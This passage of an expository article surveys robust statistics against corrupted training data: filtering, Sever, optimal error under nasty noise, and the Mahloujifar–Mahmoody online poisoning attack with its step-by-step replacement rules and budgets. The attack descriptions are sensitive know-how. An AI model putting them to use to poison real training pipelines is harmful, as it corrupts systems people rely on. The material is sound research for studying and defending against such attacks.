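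Anderson and Phillips attribute this to the covariance. The filter is designed for data with the same variance in every direction, and real embeddings don't have this property even after they are rescaled by their average variance. Quantum entropy scoring, a related method that Dong and colleagues introduced in 2019, did much better. It scores each point along all the high-variance directions together instead of one at a time. It came close to the mean of the uncorrupted embeddings on all four models, but only with an added rule that stopped it after it had removed a share 2η of the data. Even on a larger sample of image embeddings, with many more points than dimensions, the ordinary filter did not clearly beat the sample mean. The only methods that did were quantum entropy scoring and a much older technique, which splits the data into ten batches and takes the coordinate-wise median of their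 averages.

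## From estimating a mean to training a classifier on corrupted examples

An attacker who tampers with training data usually wants to spoil a trained model, such as a spam classifier, rather than an estimate of a mean. The filter used for mean estimation can also protect many such models, because training them usually involves computing a mean at every step.

A model has adjustable numbers called parameters, written here as one vector w. A loss function measures how badly the model does on one example. In linear regression, for instance, the model predicts a number y from a vector x by computing the weighted sum w·x, and the loss is ½(w·x − y)². Training means looking for the w with the smallest average loss. The gradient of an example's loss is a vector that points in the direction where moving w raises that loss fastest. In linear regression it is x(w·x − y). Gradient descent averages the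 gradients of all the examples, moves w a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats until the average gradient is close to zero.

Suppose 5 per cent of the examples are outliers, and training has stopped at a wrong w, where the inliers' gradients average g instead of zero. All the gradients together average zero, so the outliers' gradients must average −19g. Outliers can therefore keep training at w only if their gradients are large and mostly point the same way. This raises the variance of the gradients in one direction, which a filter can detect.

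### Filtering gradients

Two groups put this idea into practice in 2018. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, kept gradient descent but replaced the average gradient in each step with a robust estimate, which they computed with the dimension-halving algorithm of Lai and colleagues. Their analysis assumes that the average loss over the true source is bowl-shaped, curving upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Each step then multiplies the distance to the best parameters, w*, by some factor κ below 1 and adds a little error because the gradient is inexact. If β measures the gradient error that remains even at w*, then after t steps

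‖wₜ − w*‖ ≤ κᵗ‖w₀ − w*‖ + β/(1 − κ).

The first term soon becomes negligible. Under Huber contamination, with plenty of data, the second term is O(√(η log d)), where d is the number of parameters. For linear regression, the theorem also requires the inputs to have bounded eighth moments, because the gradient contains products of two input coordinates and the mean estimator requires those products to have bounded fourth moments.

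For linear regression with standardised inputs, w* is the mean of the vectors xy, so one robust mean estimate would be enough. But these vectors vary more when w* is longer, which makes the estimate worse. The gradients at w* contain only the noise in y, however long w* is. Prasad and colleagues compared the single estimate with robust gradient descent at a corruption rate of 10 per cent, using a w* whose length grew with the dimension. The error of the single estimate also grew, while the error of robust gradient descent stayed near 0.1.

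Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) noticed that when they filtered at every step, most rounds removed nothing, and each round took more computation than a step of gradient descent. Their algorithm, *Sever*, therefore filters less often, and only after ordinary training has finished.

1. Train the model as usual on the remaining examples.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the trained w.
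3. Run one round of the random-threshold filter on these gradients. If it removes nothing, stop. Otherwise go back to step 1 with the examples that are left.

The theorem assumes that, at every w under consideration, the inliers' gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction and their average lies within σ√η of the true average gradient. Then, even under strong contamination, Sever returns, with probability at least 9/10, a w at which the true average gradient has norm at most O(σ√η) plus the training procedure's own error. The number of parameters does not appear in this bound. The proof applies the argument for means to the gradients each time training finishes.

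A small gradient does not always mean a good model. If the loss is convex, and so has no separate dips, the model's average loss exceeds the minimum by at most about σ√η times the radius of the region searched. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the theorem guarantees only that no small change to w would help much. For linear classifiers with the two most common losses, hinge and logistic, the paper proves an excess loss of about η^(1/4), given about d/η examples. At a corruption rate of 1 per cent, that is 0.32, ignoring constant factors. This is a weak guarantee, because a classifier whose weights are all zero has a hinge loss of 1.

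### Spam and drug compounds

Sever did considerably better in experiments. Diakonikolas and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss, on 4,137 emails from Enron, with 5,116 features each. On clean data it mislabelled 3 per cent of the test emails. They then added outliers using a published poisoning algorithm with 96 settings, and compared Sever with simpler defences, such as removing the examples with the largest loss. With 1 per cent outliers, Sever's worst error across the attacks was 7.3 per cent, while the worst errors of the other methods ranged from 13.4 to 20.5 per cent.

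With 3 per cent outliers, six of the 48 attacks examined pushed Sever's error well above 7 per cent, in one case to 13.5 per cent. Sever initially missed some outliers because the model, trained with the others present, classified them correctly. The hinge loss of a confidently correct answer is zero, and so is its gradient, so these outliers got unremarkable scores. Once Sever had removed the first group and retrained, the new model misclassified many of the outliers it had missed, which then stood out. The tests had allowed only two rounds of removal, and with a third, the error under all six attacks was at most 7.4 per cent.

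For linear regression, the researchers designed their own attack. The trained w depends on the outputs y only through the sum of the vectors yx over all examples. Let s be this sum on the clean data. The attacker adds k outliers, each with input s/(αk) and output −α, for some number α. Together they contribute −s, so the total is zero and the trained model is w = 0, which predicts zero for every input. The researchers then adjusted the two numbers separately and scattered the points slightly, so that none of the simple defences they tried could tell the outliers from ordinary data.

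They used this attack on data about 4,084 chemical compounds, where the task was to predict each compound's activity against a protein. With 10 per cent outliers, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 on clean data. Most of the simple defences did worse than no defence, because they mainly discarded genuine compounds and so increased the outliers' share of the remaining data.

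The theorem does not cover these results. At a corruption rate of 1 per cent, d/η is more than 500,000 emails, over a hundred times the number available. The attackers only added examples, and the program, like the one in the 2017 tests, needed η as an input. *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation* (Liu, Li and Caramanis, 2019) points out that the guarantees for robust gradient methods generally need at least about as many examples as parameters. Many neural networks have far more parameters than training examples. The paper avoids this requirement only for models in which most parameters are zero.

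### When most of the data are corrupt

All these guarantees assume that outliers are a minority, because no single answer is safe once half the data are corrupt. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) therefore lets the learner return a short list of answers, at least one of which must be accurate. This is called list-decodable learning, a term Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008. If 90 per cent of the points are corrupt, the attacker can build about nine decoy clusters as large as the real one, so the list needs about ten entries. Outliers spread more thinly cannot imitate the real cluster, and outliers close to it do little harm. For inliers with variance at most σ² in every direction, some entry in the list is within about σ/√(1 − η) of the true mean, or roughly 3σ when η is 0.9. A user needs only about log m hand-checked examples to choose among m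 entries.

### Mistakes on altered and deleted examples

A classifier is judged by its risk. Under nasty noise, the best possible risk is 2η for learners that do not randomise their answers, which is much better than a bound of order η^(1/4). For learners that randomise, the best multiple of η was unknown until 2026.

The brute-force search for the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training set is called empirical risk minimisation. Suppose the true rule belongs to the class under study, and an attacker deletes 100 of 10,000 messages and writes 100 new ones. The true rule gets every surviving message right, so it makes at most 100 mistakes on the corrupted set, and the chosen rule makes no more than that. But if the chosen rule agrees with every fake, it may make up to 100 mistakes on genuine messages. It may also be wrong about the 100 deleted messages, which the learner never saw. It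 can therefore make up to 200 mistakes on the original 10,000 messages, an error rate of 2η. With enough data, the risk on fresh messages is about the same.

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz showed in 2002 why no learner with fixed answers can do better. Suppose that one newsletter makes up 2 per cent of all mail, and that two candidate rules agree except on whether this newsletter is spam. An attacker with a corruption rate of 1 per cent can relabel half of the copies. Half are then marked as spam whichever rule is true, so the learner cannot tell which rule is correct. Its classifier must still give the newsletter a single label, and if that label is wrong, its risk is 2 per cent.

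### Randomised answers

A classifier that flips a coin for each copy of the newsletter has a risk of 1 per cent under either rule. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proved that randomised answers help in general and found the best possible error for each kind of attacker.

| Setting | Best error with fixed answers | Best error with randomised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | ½ · η/(1 − η) |
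| Nasty noise, learner does not know the input distribution | 2η | 3η/2 |
| Nasty noise, learner knows the input distribution | 2η | η |

The input distribution describes how often each kind of message occurs, regardless of its label. A learner can use it to detect when some kinds of message have become rarer or more common than they should be. A large sample of unlabelled messages that no attacker has touched can replace a full description of the distribution.

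Blanc notes that the spam filter's coin flips matter only for inputs common enough to appear many times in the data, like the newsletter. If no single input is common, the learner can flip one coin per input in advance and keep the result. The classifier then gives fixed answers with almost the same error.

### Charging each candidate for corruption

To reach η, the learner has to do well whichever candidate rule is true. It cannot come close to all of them, because a class may contain both a rule and its exact opposite. Blanc therefore allows the classifier more error against some candidates than others. For each candidate rule c, the learner estimates what fraction of the data an attacker would have had to alter if c were true. It then looks for a single randomised classifier that disagrees with each c by at most the estimate for that c. Because the attacker altered a fraction η of the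 data, the estimate for the true rule is at most about η, and so is the classifier's risk. The learner doesn't need to know η or which rule is true.

The estimate combines two kinds of evidence. If c disagrees with 3 per cent of the labels, the attacker must have altered at least 3 per cent of the examples. And if some kind of message makes up 5 per cent of the training set but only 2 per cent of clean mail, the attacker must have inserted about 3 per cent. Let f be a detector that flags certain messages. The estimate is the largest value, over a suitable family of detectors, of

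Pr[c(x) ≠ y or f(x) = 1] − Pr[f(x) = 1],

where the first probability refers to the corrupted training set and the second to clean inputs.

Labels alone would not be enough. Suppose the attacker deletes half of the copies of the newsletter, all genuine, and replaces them with correctly labelled copies of some other common message. The rule "the newsletter is genuine" now agrees with every label in the training set, and the rule "the newsletter is spam" disagrees with 1 per cent of them. If we used only the labels, the classifier would be allowed no error against the first rule and 1 per cent against the second. No classifier can meet both limits, because having no error against the first rule requires always answering "genuine" to the newsletter, which gives an error of 2 per cent against the second. But the other message is now too common by 1 per cent of the training set, and counting this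 excess adds 1 per cent to both estimates. The limits become 1 and 2 per cent, and always answering "genuine" satisfies both.

Blanc treated the problem as a game to prove that a suitable classifier always exists. One player picks a candidate rule, and the other picks a classifier and tries to stay within the limit. If the first player picks rules at random with known probabilities, the second can stay within the limit on average by using a majority vote of the rules, weighted by those probabilities. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some random mixture of such votes then stays within the limit against every rule. But this proof gives no fast way to find the mixture. Blanc left open whether a fast algorithm could find it using an *oracle*, a subroutine that takes any data set and instantly returns the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on it.

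### Finding the classifier in rounds

*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, September 2026) answered this question with an algorithm that reaches η + ε for any ε above zero. The algorithm plays the game repeatedly. In each round it takes the majority vote of a weighted mixture of candidate rules, then moves some weight towards the rule for which the votes so far have exceeded their limits by the most. Finding that rule amounts to minimising mistakes on a reweighted data set, so one call to the oracle is enough. The final classifier picks a round at random and uses that round's vote.

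With the relabelled newsletter, the algorithm might start with all its weight on "spam". Its error against the rule "genuine" is then 2 per cent, above the 1 per cent limit, so the algorithm shifts weight towards "genuine" until that label has the majority. The majority keeps switching between the two labels, and the vote in a randomly chosen round is "spam" about half the time.

The proof uses a result from online optimisation, the study of repeated decisions under changing rewards. Let the reward for a rule in a given round be the vote's error against that rule minus the limit for it. Blanc's majority-vote argument keeps the average reward of the algorithm's own mixture below about ε in every round. A standard theorem then says that over T rounds no single rule can collect more total reward than the algorithm's mixtures did, except for a "regret" that grows only like T^(3/4). This includes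 the true rule, although the algorithm never learns which one it is. Dividing by T gives

average error against the true rule ≤ η + O(ε) + regret/T,

and the last term shrinks to nothing as T grows.

For many classes, no fast oracle exists. The simplest is halfspaces, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, as a linear spam filter does. Finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard. Klivans and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm, which needs no oracle and works for any class whose rules are close to low-degree polynomials on clean data. It uses gradient steps to adjust the coefficients of a polynomial, rather than mixtures of rules, and classifies each example by the polynomial's sign.

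A polynomial that follows the true rule closely on clean inputs may still take enormous values at inputs the attacker chooses. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (2025) dealt with this problem by filtering the data once and then fitting a polynomial, which gives an error of 2η + ε. The new algorithm filters again in every round, with weights that depend on the current polynomial. Repeated filtering is safe because, apart from a small loss at the start, it removes at least as many corrupted examples as clean ones. The researchers thought of filtering within the rounds, asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to complete the proof, and then checked it.

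### How efficient the algorithms are

Both algorithms run in polynomial time for any fixed ε, but neither is practical as it stands. The first runs for (300/ε)⁴ rounds. For ε = 0.1, that means about 80 trillion calls to the oracle, each of which may require solving an intractable problem.

The second takes about d^(1/ε²) steps to learn a single halfspace, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. This is because the approximation needs a polynomial of degree about 1/ε², and a polynomial of degree ℓ in d variables can have about d^ℓ coefficients. For ε = 0.1 the exponent is about 100, which means about 10¹⁰⁰ steps with ten features and about 10²⁶⁰ with 400. At ε = 0.5 the exponent falls to about 4, but the guarantee is then worse than guessing.

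A much better algorithm with the same guarantee is unlikely. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) review the evidence for the easier case, in which the attacker changes only labels and the features are random yes-or-no values, in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*. Even in this case, replacing 1/ε² in the exponent with a smaller power of 1/ε would give faster algorithms for learning parities from noisy data, which researchers have long failed to find.

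The long running time comes from requiring the multiple of η in the error to be exactly 1. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise*, had already shown how to learn halfspaces under nasty noise with error O(η), in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, when the clean inputs are Gaussian. Their method starts from the average product of the label and each feature. These averages determine a halfspace, and since they are means, a filter can estimate them from corrupted data. Reducing the error from O(η) to η + ε saves a constant factor but raises the exponent in the running time from a fixed number to about 1/ε².

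For yes-or-no features, such as whether a word occurs in a message, the algorithm of Chandrasekaran and colleagues also runs in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε, but its error bound is η raised to a small power. When the attacker changes only labels, the proof gives a bound of η^(1/25). At a corruption rate of 1 per cent, this bound is 0.83, which is worse than a coin flip. It drops below ½ only when fewer than about three labels in 100 million are wrong.

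### Assumptions about the clean data

Fast learners need assumptions about the inputs. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Daniely on learning halfspaces with arbitrary input distributions. If certain standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, no fast learner can do noticeably better than guessing in this setting, however small a constant η is. Without such assumptions, only very rare corruption is harmless. A learner that needs m clean examples will probably see no outliers if η is far below 1/m, and Blanc and colleagues raise the tolerable rate to about (log m)/m under nasty noise. For m = 10,000, that is roughly nine corrupted messages out of 10,000, up to a constant factor.

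The assumptions vary in strength. Sever requires a bound on the variance of the clean gradients in every direction, and Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real data often vary much more in a few directions than in the rest. The polynomial algorithm of Klivans and colleagues requires *hypercontractivity*, meaning that low-degree polynomials of the clean inputs rarely take values far above their average size. Gaussian inputs satisfy this, and so do independent yes-or-no features if neither answer is too rare. The theorems on nasty noise also assume that some rule in the class labels every clean example correctly, but people disagree about how to label some messages in real mail.

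Reaching η instead of 3η/2 also needs the sample of untouched, unlabelled messages. Someone has to make sure that it is a fair sample of real mail, and under Blanc's bound it must be somewhat larger than the labelled sample. An email provider that gets its training data from its users would therefore need a second large source of mail that the attacker cannot write to.

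## How a polynomial-time attacker makes a rare failure almost certain

Suppose one clean training set in ten produces a spam filter that blocks a notice from a customer's bank, so the initial failure probability p is 0.1. Between 2017 and 2019, Saeed Mahloujifar, Mohammad Mahmoody and their co-authors proved that an attacker can make such a mistake happen almost every time. The last version of the attack runs in polynomial time and replaces, on average, about 2,100 of a million training examples.

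### Tampering at random positions

The work began in cryptography, where encryption programs need random bits. Austrin and colleagues studied a computer virus that reads all of these bits but can change each one only with a fixed probability, and showed that it can still skew the result of any efficient computation on them. In 2017 Mahloujifar and Mahmoody extended this attack from single bits to blocks of any kind of data. In one application, each block was a labelled training example. Their attacker is a malicious-noise attacker that may insert only correctly labelled examples that the true source could have produced. Whenever it is randomly allowed to change an example, it either keeps the example or replaces it with a single new draw from the source.

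This attacker has only a modest effect. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017) gives a stronger attack at random positions, which may draw several candidate replacements for an example instead of one. It raises the probability of a failure from p to at least about

p / (1 − η(1 − p)).

With p = 0.1 and a corruption rate of 10 per cent, this guarantees only a rise from 10 to 11 per cent. To be sure of reaching 50 per cent, the attacker would have to control 89 per cent of the data.

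The random positions limit this attacker. Suppose a filter blocks a newsletter unless its training set contains at least one copy, and one training set in ten contains none. The average number of copies is about 2.3. If the attacker can change only a random tenth of the examples, it removes a tenth of the copies on average, which raises the failure probability to about 12.6 per cent. An attacker who can choose which examples to replace makes the filter fail every time by removing all the copies, which takes only 2.3 replacements on average.

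Whether the attacker can choose which examples to corrupt also matters for risk. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that if all labels are correct and some rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly, tampering at random positions cannot prevent learning, even when η is close to 1. Genuine examples of every kind still arrive, so the learner only needs more data. An attacker who sees each example before deciding whether to replace it can prevent learning in some cases, by replacing every example on which two candidate rules disagree.

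### Concentration of measure

The same three researchers then studied attackers who choose which examples to replace. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proved that such an attacker needs to replace only about √n of n examples. The proof relies on concentration of measure.

Suppose a crude spam filter gives any message it cannot classify whichever label is more common in its training set. Half of all mail is spam, the training set has a million messages, and a genuine notice from a bank arrives that is unlike any of them. The filter blocks the notice if the training set contains more spam than genuine mail, which happens half the time. The number of spam messages has a standard deviation of 500, so 99 per cent of training sets contain at least 498,800 of them. In all of these cases, an attacker can make the filter block the notice by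 replacing at most about 1,200 genuine messages with spam, or 0.12 per cent of the data.

The training sets that lead to failure are easy to describe in this example, but concentration of measure gives much the same result for any learner and any failure. Let F be the set of all training sets on which the learner fails, and let the distance between two training sets be the number of positions at which they differ. If F has constant probability, almost every training set lies within a constant multiple of √n of F. This requires only that the examples are drawn independently, which makes the set of possible training sets a *product space*.

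The proof is short. For a training set S, let D(S) be the smallest number of replacements that turn S into a member of F. Replacing one example changes D by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality says that a quantity with this property falls t or more below its average with probability at most e^(−2t²/n). Let a be the average of D. Since D is zero exactly when S is in F, which has probability p, it follows that

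p ≤ e^(−2a²/n), and hence a ≤ √(n·ln(1/p)/2).

For a million examples and p = 0.1, the average distance to a failing training set is therefore at most about 1,100 examples. An attacker who always moves to the nearest failing set makes the learner fail every time and replaces no more than that many examples on average. If the number of replacements is capped, a cap of √(n·ln(1/(pδ))) is enough for the attacker to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. For the same n and p, with δ = 0.01, this cap is about 2,600 examples.

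These formulas depend only on the logarithm of p, so an attacker can make even extremely rare failures likely. An attacker with unlimited computing power who corrupts 1 per cent of a million examples can raise the probability of any failure to one half if it starts above about 10⁻⁴³. A learner can therefore protect an individual input only if its probability of error on that input is extraordinarily small when it trains on clean data. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) reports that Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody proved in 2021 that, when attackers know the test input, learning can withstand them only if η shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.

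### Why a nearby failure is hard to find

The 2018 proof shows that a failing training set exists nearby but gives no fast way to find it. The attacker also needs to see the whole training set before changing anything.

Random changes are a poor way to search. Suppose a training set for the majority filter has 1,000 fewer spam messages than the attacker needs. Replacing 2,000 randomly chosen messages with fresh ones typically changes the number of spam messages by only about 30. Someone who knows how this filter works would replace genuine messages with spam. But a theorem about all learners cannot assume such knowledge, so the attacker may have to run the learner to find out which examples help.

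Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) proved in *Computational Concentration of Measure* that two natural strategies cannot work in polynomial time for every failure. One is to try only training sets that the attacker could produce from the original within its budget. The other is to choose all the training sets to try before seeing any results. An efficient attacker must therefore run the learner on training sets very different from the original, even though it is looking for one close to it.

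### The attack

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody found a fast attack of this kind in November 2018. The attacker reads the examples in order and, at each position, estimates how likely the learner is to fail if all the remaining examples come fresh from the source. It does this by completing the training set at random many times, training the learner on each version and counting the failures. Let a now stand for this chance of failure. It starts at p and is either 0 or 1 once the last example is in place.

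At each position, the attacker follows three rules, which depend on a small threshold τ.

1. Draw some candidate examples from the source and estimate a for each. If the best candidate raises a by at least τ, insert it, whatever example has actually arrived.
2. Otherwise, estimate a for the example that has arrived. If keeping it would lower a by τ or more, insert the best candidate instead.
3. Otherwise, keep the example.

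To raise the failure probability from p to a target q, the attacker sets τ to about p/(2√(n·ln(2/(1 − q)))). For the majority filter, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.99, τ is about 0.0001. At the start, one extra spam message raises a by 0.0004, so the attacker inserts spam. After about 1,600 positions, roughly half of which would have held spam anyway, a has reached 94 per cent and another spam message would add less than τ, so the attacker waits. If a long run of genuine mail reduces the surplus of spam, each extra spam message raises a by more, and the attacker starts inserting again. The attacker also resumes towards the end of the data, when few messages remain and each one has a larger effect on a.

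### Why the attack succeeds

If nobody interferes, the average change in a at each step is zero, because a is already an average over everything that might come next. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is the standard example.

Apart from small estimation errors, each example that the attacker keeps raises or lowers a by less than τ. The average effect of these examples is not negative, because the second rule removes only those that would lower a by a large amount. The examples that the attacker inserts never lower a. So a can end at 0 only if the kept examples together lower it by at least p, its starting value.

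Azuma's inequality limits the chance of that. For n steps of size at most τ, it gives a probability of at most

e^(−p²/(2nτ²)).

A random walk with n steps of size τ usually ends within a few multiples of τ√n of its starting point. If τ is several times smaller than p/√n, the walk is therefore very unlikely to fall by a total of p.

The same quantity bounds the number of replacements. Each replacement makes a at least τ higher, on average, than it would have been without it. Since a starts at p and cannot exceed 1, the average number of replacements is at most about (1 − p)/τ. With the value of τ above, and allowing for estimation errors, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody obtain an average budget of at most

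(2/p) · √(n·ln(2/(1 − q))).

For a million examples and a target of 99 per cent, the budget is about 9,200 replacements if p is 0.5, 46,000 if p is 0.1, and 460,000, nearly half the data, if p is 0.01. When p is below about 0.005, the budget exceeds the size of the training set, so the theorem is not useful. The budget is also only an average, and the attacker may need many more replacements on some training sets.

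### Measuring gains by ratio

The attack needs many replacements for rare failures because it measures gains by subtraction. If p is 0.01, a total fall of one percentage point ends the attack, so the threshold has to be tiny, about 0.0002 percentage points in the example with a million training examples. The attacker keeps using this threshold even after a has risen to 50 per cent, and wastes many replacements preventing losses that are by then too small to matter.

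Etesami and colleagues solved this problem by measuring gains as ratios. Their attacker inserts the best candidate if it multiplies a by at least e^λ, and replaces an arriving example if keeping it would divide a by at least e^λ. For a million examples and p = 0.01, λ is about 0.003, so the threshold is a relative change of about 0.3 per cent, which is about 0.003 percentage points when a is 1 per cent and 0.15 percentage points when a is 50 per cent.

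If the attacker could calculate *a* exactly, this attack would always succeed. Each example it keeps divides *a* by less than e^λ, so none of them can reduce *a* to 0. Since *a* must end at either 0 or 1, it ends at 1.

The budget follows from the logarithm of a, which has to climb from ln p to 0, a total of ln(1/p). Each replacement adds at least λ to it, compared with a bound on what the arriving example would have contributed. The kept examples pull it down slightly, because equal percentage gains and losses do not cancel: a quantity that rises by 10 per cent and then falls by 10 per cent ends at 99 per cent of its original value. This loss averages at most λ²/2 per example. Therefore

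λ × (average number of replacements) ≤ ln(1/p) + nλ²/2.

The best choice is λ = √(2·ln(1/p)/n), which gives an average budget of √(2n·ln(1/p)). This is only twice the bound for an attacker with unlimited computing power.

The table gives upper bounds on the average number of replacements in a training set of a million examples. The subtraction rule has a target of 99 per cent. The attacker with unlimited computing power reaches certainty, and the ratio rule can get as close to certainty as desired by running longer.

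| Initial failure probability p | Unlimited computing power | Fast attack, subtraction rule | Fast attack, ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 590 | 9,200 | 1,200 |
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 46,000 | 2,100 |
| 0.01 | 1,500 | 460,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,900 | No useful bound | 3,700 |

In practice the attacker must estimate a by sampling, and it cannot estimate a very small probability accurately without an enormous number of trials. Etesami and colleagues therefore make the attacker give up if a falls far below p, and prove that this rarely happens. The final attack fails with probability at most δ and never needs more than

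O(√(n·ln(1/(pδ))))

replacements. Up to a constant factor, this matches the limit for an attacker with unlimited computing power. The constant is not large. The chance that the idealised attack needs more than k replacements is at most about e^(−k²/4n)/p, so for p = 0.01 a limit of about 6,100 is enough 99 per cent of the time.

No attack that works for every failure can use many fewer changes, because making the majority filter fail takes on the order of √n. Some individual failures take far fewer, such as that of the filter that fails with just one copy of a newsletter.

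Since the budget grows like √n, the attacker must replace a smaller share of the data as the training set grows. For p = 0.1, the ratio rule replaces on average at most 6.8 per cent of a thousand examples, but at most 0.2 per cent of a million. This comparison holds p fixed, whereas many learners fail less often when they have more data. If p shrinks exponentially with n, ln(1/p) grows in proportion to n and the budget is a constant fraction of the data, as it is for the robust estimators.

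### Coin tossing and evasion

The method behind the 2018 attack comes from a problem about coin tossing, in which n parties who do not trust each other want to agree on a random bit. Each party sends one message, and a public rule converts the messages into heads or tails. If every party tosses a coin and the majority wins, an attacker who corrupts somewhat more than √n parties can make the result they want almost certain, by the same arithmetic as for the majority filter. Kalai, Komargodski and Raz showed in 2018 that about √n corruptions are enough against any protocol of this form.

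For a poisoning attacker, the messages are training examples, the public rule is the learner, and heads means failure. But Mahloujifar and Mahmoody could not use the coin-tossing attack directly. It took exponential time. The cheat also had to choose which party to corrupt before seeing that party's message, so they could not always bias the result in the direction they wanted. As in the newsletter example, suppose the outcome is heads unless somebody sends a certain rare message. A cheat can force tails by having one party send it, but to force heads, they must know who is about to send it.

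Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attacker sees each example before deciding whether to replace it, so it can always push towards failure. Their result also applies to coin tossing, where a polynomial-time attacker who reads messages before delivery can force its chosen outcome by changing on the order of √n of them. Etesami and colleagues extended this to outcomes that are initially rare, such as those with probability 1/n, but the number of changes then gains a logarithmic factor under the square root.

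The same theorem gives an evasion attack if n is the number of features in a single input, instead of the number of training examples, and p is the trained classifier's risk. For a message with 10,000 independent features and a classifier with a risk of 1 per cent, the ratio rule finds a misclassified input by changing about 300 features on average. The attack must check the true label of each altered input, because the aim is an input that the classifier gets wrong, not just one whose label has changed. Etesami and colleagues also proved versions for Gaussian inputs and for points on a sphere, though the distances are not always the best possible. The theorem for separate features requires them to be independent, which neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not. Etesami and colleagues say that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or speech.

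### What the attacker needs

The fast poisoning attack is *online*, meaning that the attacker decides about each example without knowing the later ones, and so can tamper with data while somebody is still collecting them. It is also *black-box*, meaning that the attacker runs the learner without needing to understand how it works. All the inserted examples come from the true source and have correct labels, so checking the labels would not reveal the tampering. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's 2017 attack has the same property, and they observed that nobody could prove in court that the data were not honestly collected.

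The attacker can choose any failure that it can test for efficiently, such as the filter blocking a particular message or having a risk above 5 per cent. The attacker has to estimate risk from fresh examples, so the theorem guarantees only a risk above a slightly lower threshold, in this case 4.95 per cent. The learner must be deterministic, because otherwise the same training set could lead to failure on one run and not on another. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that their 2018 argument also covers randomised learners if the failure is defined as a property of the training set, for example that the learner blocks the bank's notice in more than half of its runs on that set.

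The main practical obstacle is the number of training runs, because the attacker has to retrain the learner for every random completion of the data. For the majority filter with a million examples, the subtraction rule has to detect changes of about 0.0001 in the chance of failure, which takes on the order of 100 million runs. Even with a single candidate at each of the million positions, that comes to about 10¹⁴ runs. If each took one second, the attack would last about three million years. The running time that Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prove is even longer, growing like n¹², which is 10⁷² for a million examples.

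Small models are much more vulnerable. With a thousand examples and p = 0.1, an attacker using the ratio rule initially has to detect changes of about 0.007 in the chance of failure. By the same rough calculation, this takes about 20 million runs, multiplied by the number of candidates tried at each position. If the model trains in a hundredth of a second, 20 million runs take two or three days. Against large models, practical attackers need shortcuts, such as estimating which training examples most influence a given prediction, which Koh and Liang studied in 2017.

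The attacker also needs access to the data source. To attack an email provider's filter, it would have to draw realistic samples of all the provider's mail, label them correctly, read the training examples as they arrive, and replace any it chose. An employee with access to the training pipeline might be able to do this. A spammer who controls a random selection of user accounts could not choose which examples to replace, so they would be limited to the much weaker attacks of 2017.

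## Why the two results do not contradict each other

Suppose an attacker may replace 1 per cent of a million training examples, or 10,000 of them. The defence theorems guarantee that a robust estimate stays close to the truth whatever the attacker does. But the attack theorem shows that an attacker can take a failure that occurs in one clean training set in ten and make it almost certain, with about 2,100 replacements on average. The two results seem to contradict each other because the attacker succeeds with far fewer changes than the defence tolerates.

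Mahloujifar and Mahmoody wrote in 2018 that their result does not contradict the results on robust estimators, because their attack works only on a failure that already happens without it, perhaps once in a thousand training sets, and makes that failure common. A year later, Etesami and colleagues added that defences estimate the parameters of a distribution or limit a classifier's risk, whereas their attack raises the probability of a yes-or-no property. If that property is having an error above some threshold, an error just above the threshold counts as much as a huge one.

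### Ten thousand measurements

A statistician draws 10,000 numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and estimates the mean by the sample average. The average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its error exceeds 0.0067 half the time. If we call an error that large a failure, the initial failure probability p is 0.5.

An attacker now replaces 100 of the numbers, picked at random, with the value 3. This raises the average by 100 × 3/10,000 = 0.03, so it lies near 0.03, give or take 0.01. By changing √n of the numbers, the attacker has raised the chance that the error exceeds 0.0067 from about 50 per cent to about 99 per cent, but the error is still only about 0.03.

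The same attack works on the median, which, unlike the sample average, is a robust estimator. The median's standard deviation here is 0.0125, so its error exceeds 0.0085 half the time even without an attack. An attacker who moves 100 points across the median, in the direction in which it already errs, shifts it by another 0.025 and guarantees an error above 0.0085. The defence theorem also holds, because no choice of 100 replacements can shift the median much further than that. The attacker therefore has almost no chance of causing an error above 0.1.

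Making failure almost certain matters even less in high dimensions. With 10,000 points in 400 dimensions, the sample average of clean data nearly always has an error between 0.18 and 0.22, and the error exceeds 0.2 about half the time. An attacker can make an error above 0.2 almost certain by placing 100 points at distance 3 from the true mean, in the direction of the existing error, but this only raises the error from about 0.2 to about 0.23.

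### How reliable a robust learner must be

The attacker could instead aim for an error above 0.1, which the median of 10,000 clean draws has with a probability p of about 10⁻¹⁵. The attack theorem covers this failure too, but the number of replacements it allows the attacker grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so larger errors, which are rarer in clean data, require more of them. An attacker with unlimited computing power needs at most about 410 replacements on average. A direct count gives nearly the same number, because the attacker has to push the median past the roughly 4 per cent of points that lie between 0 and 0.1.

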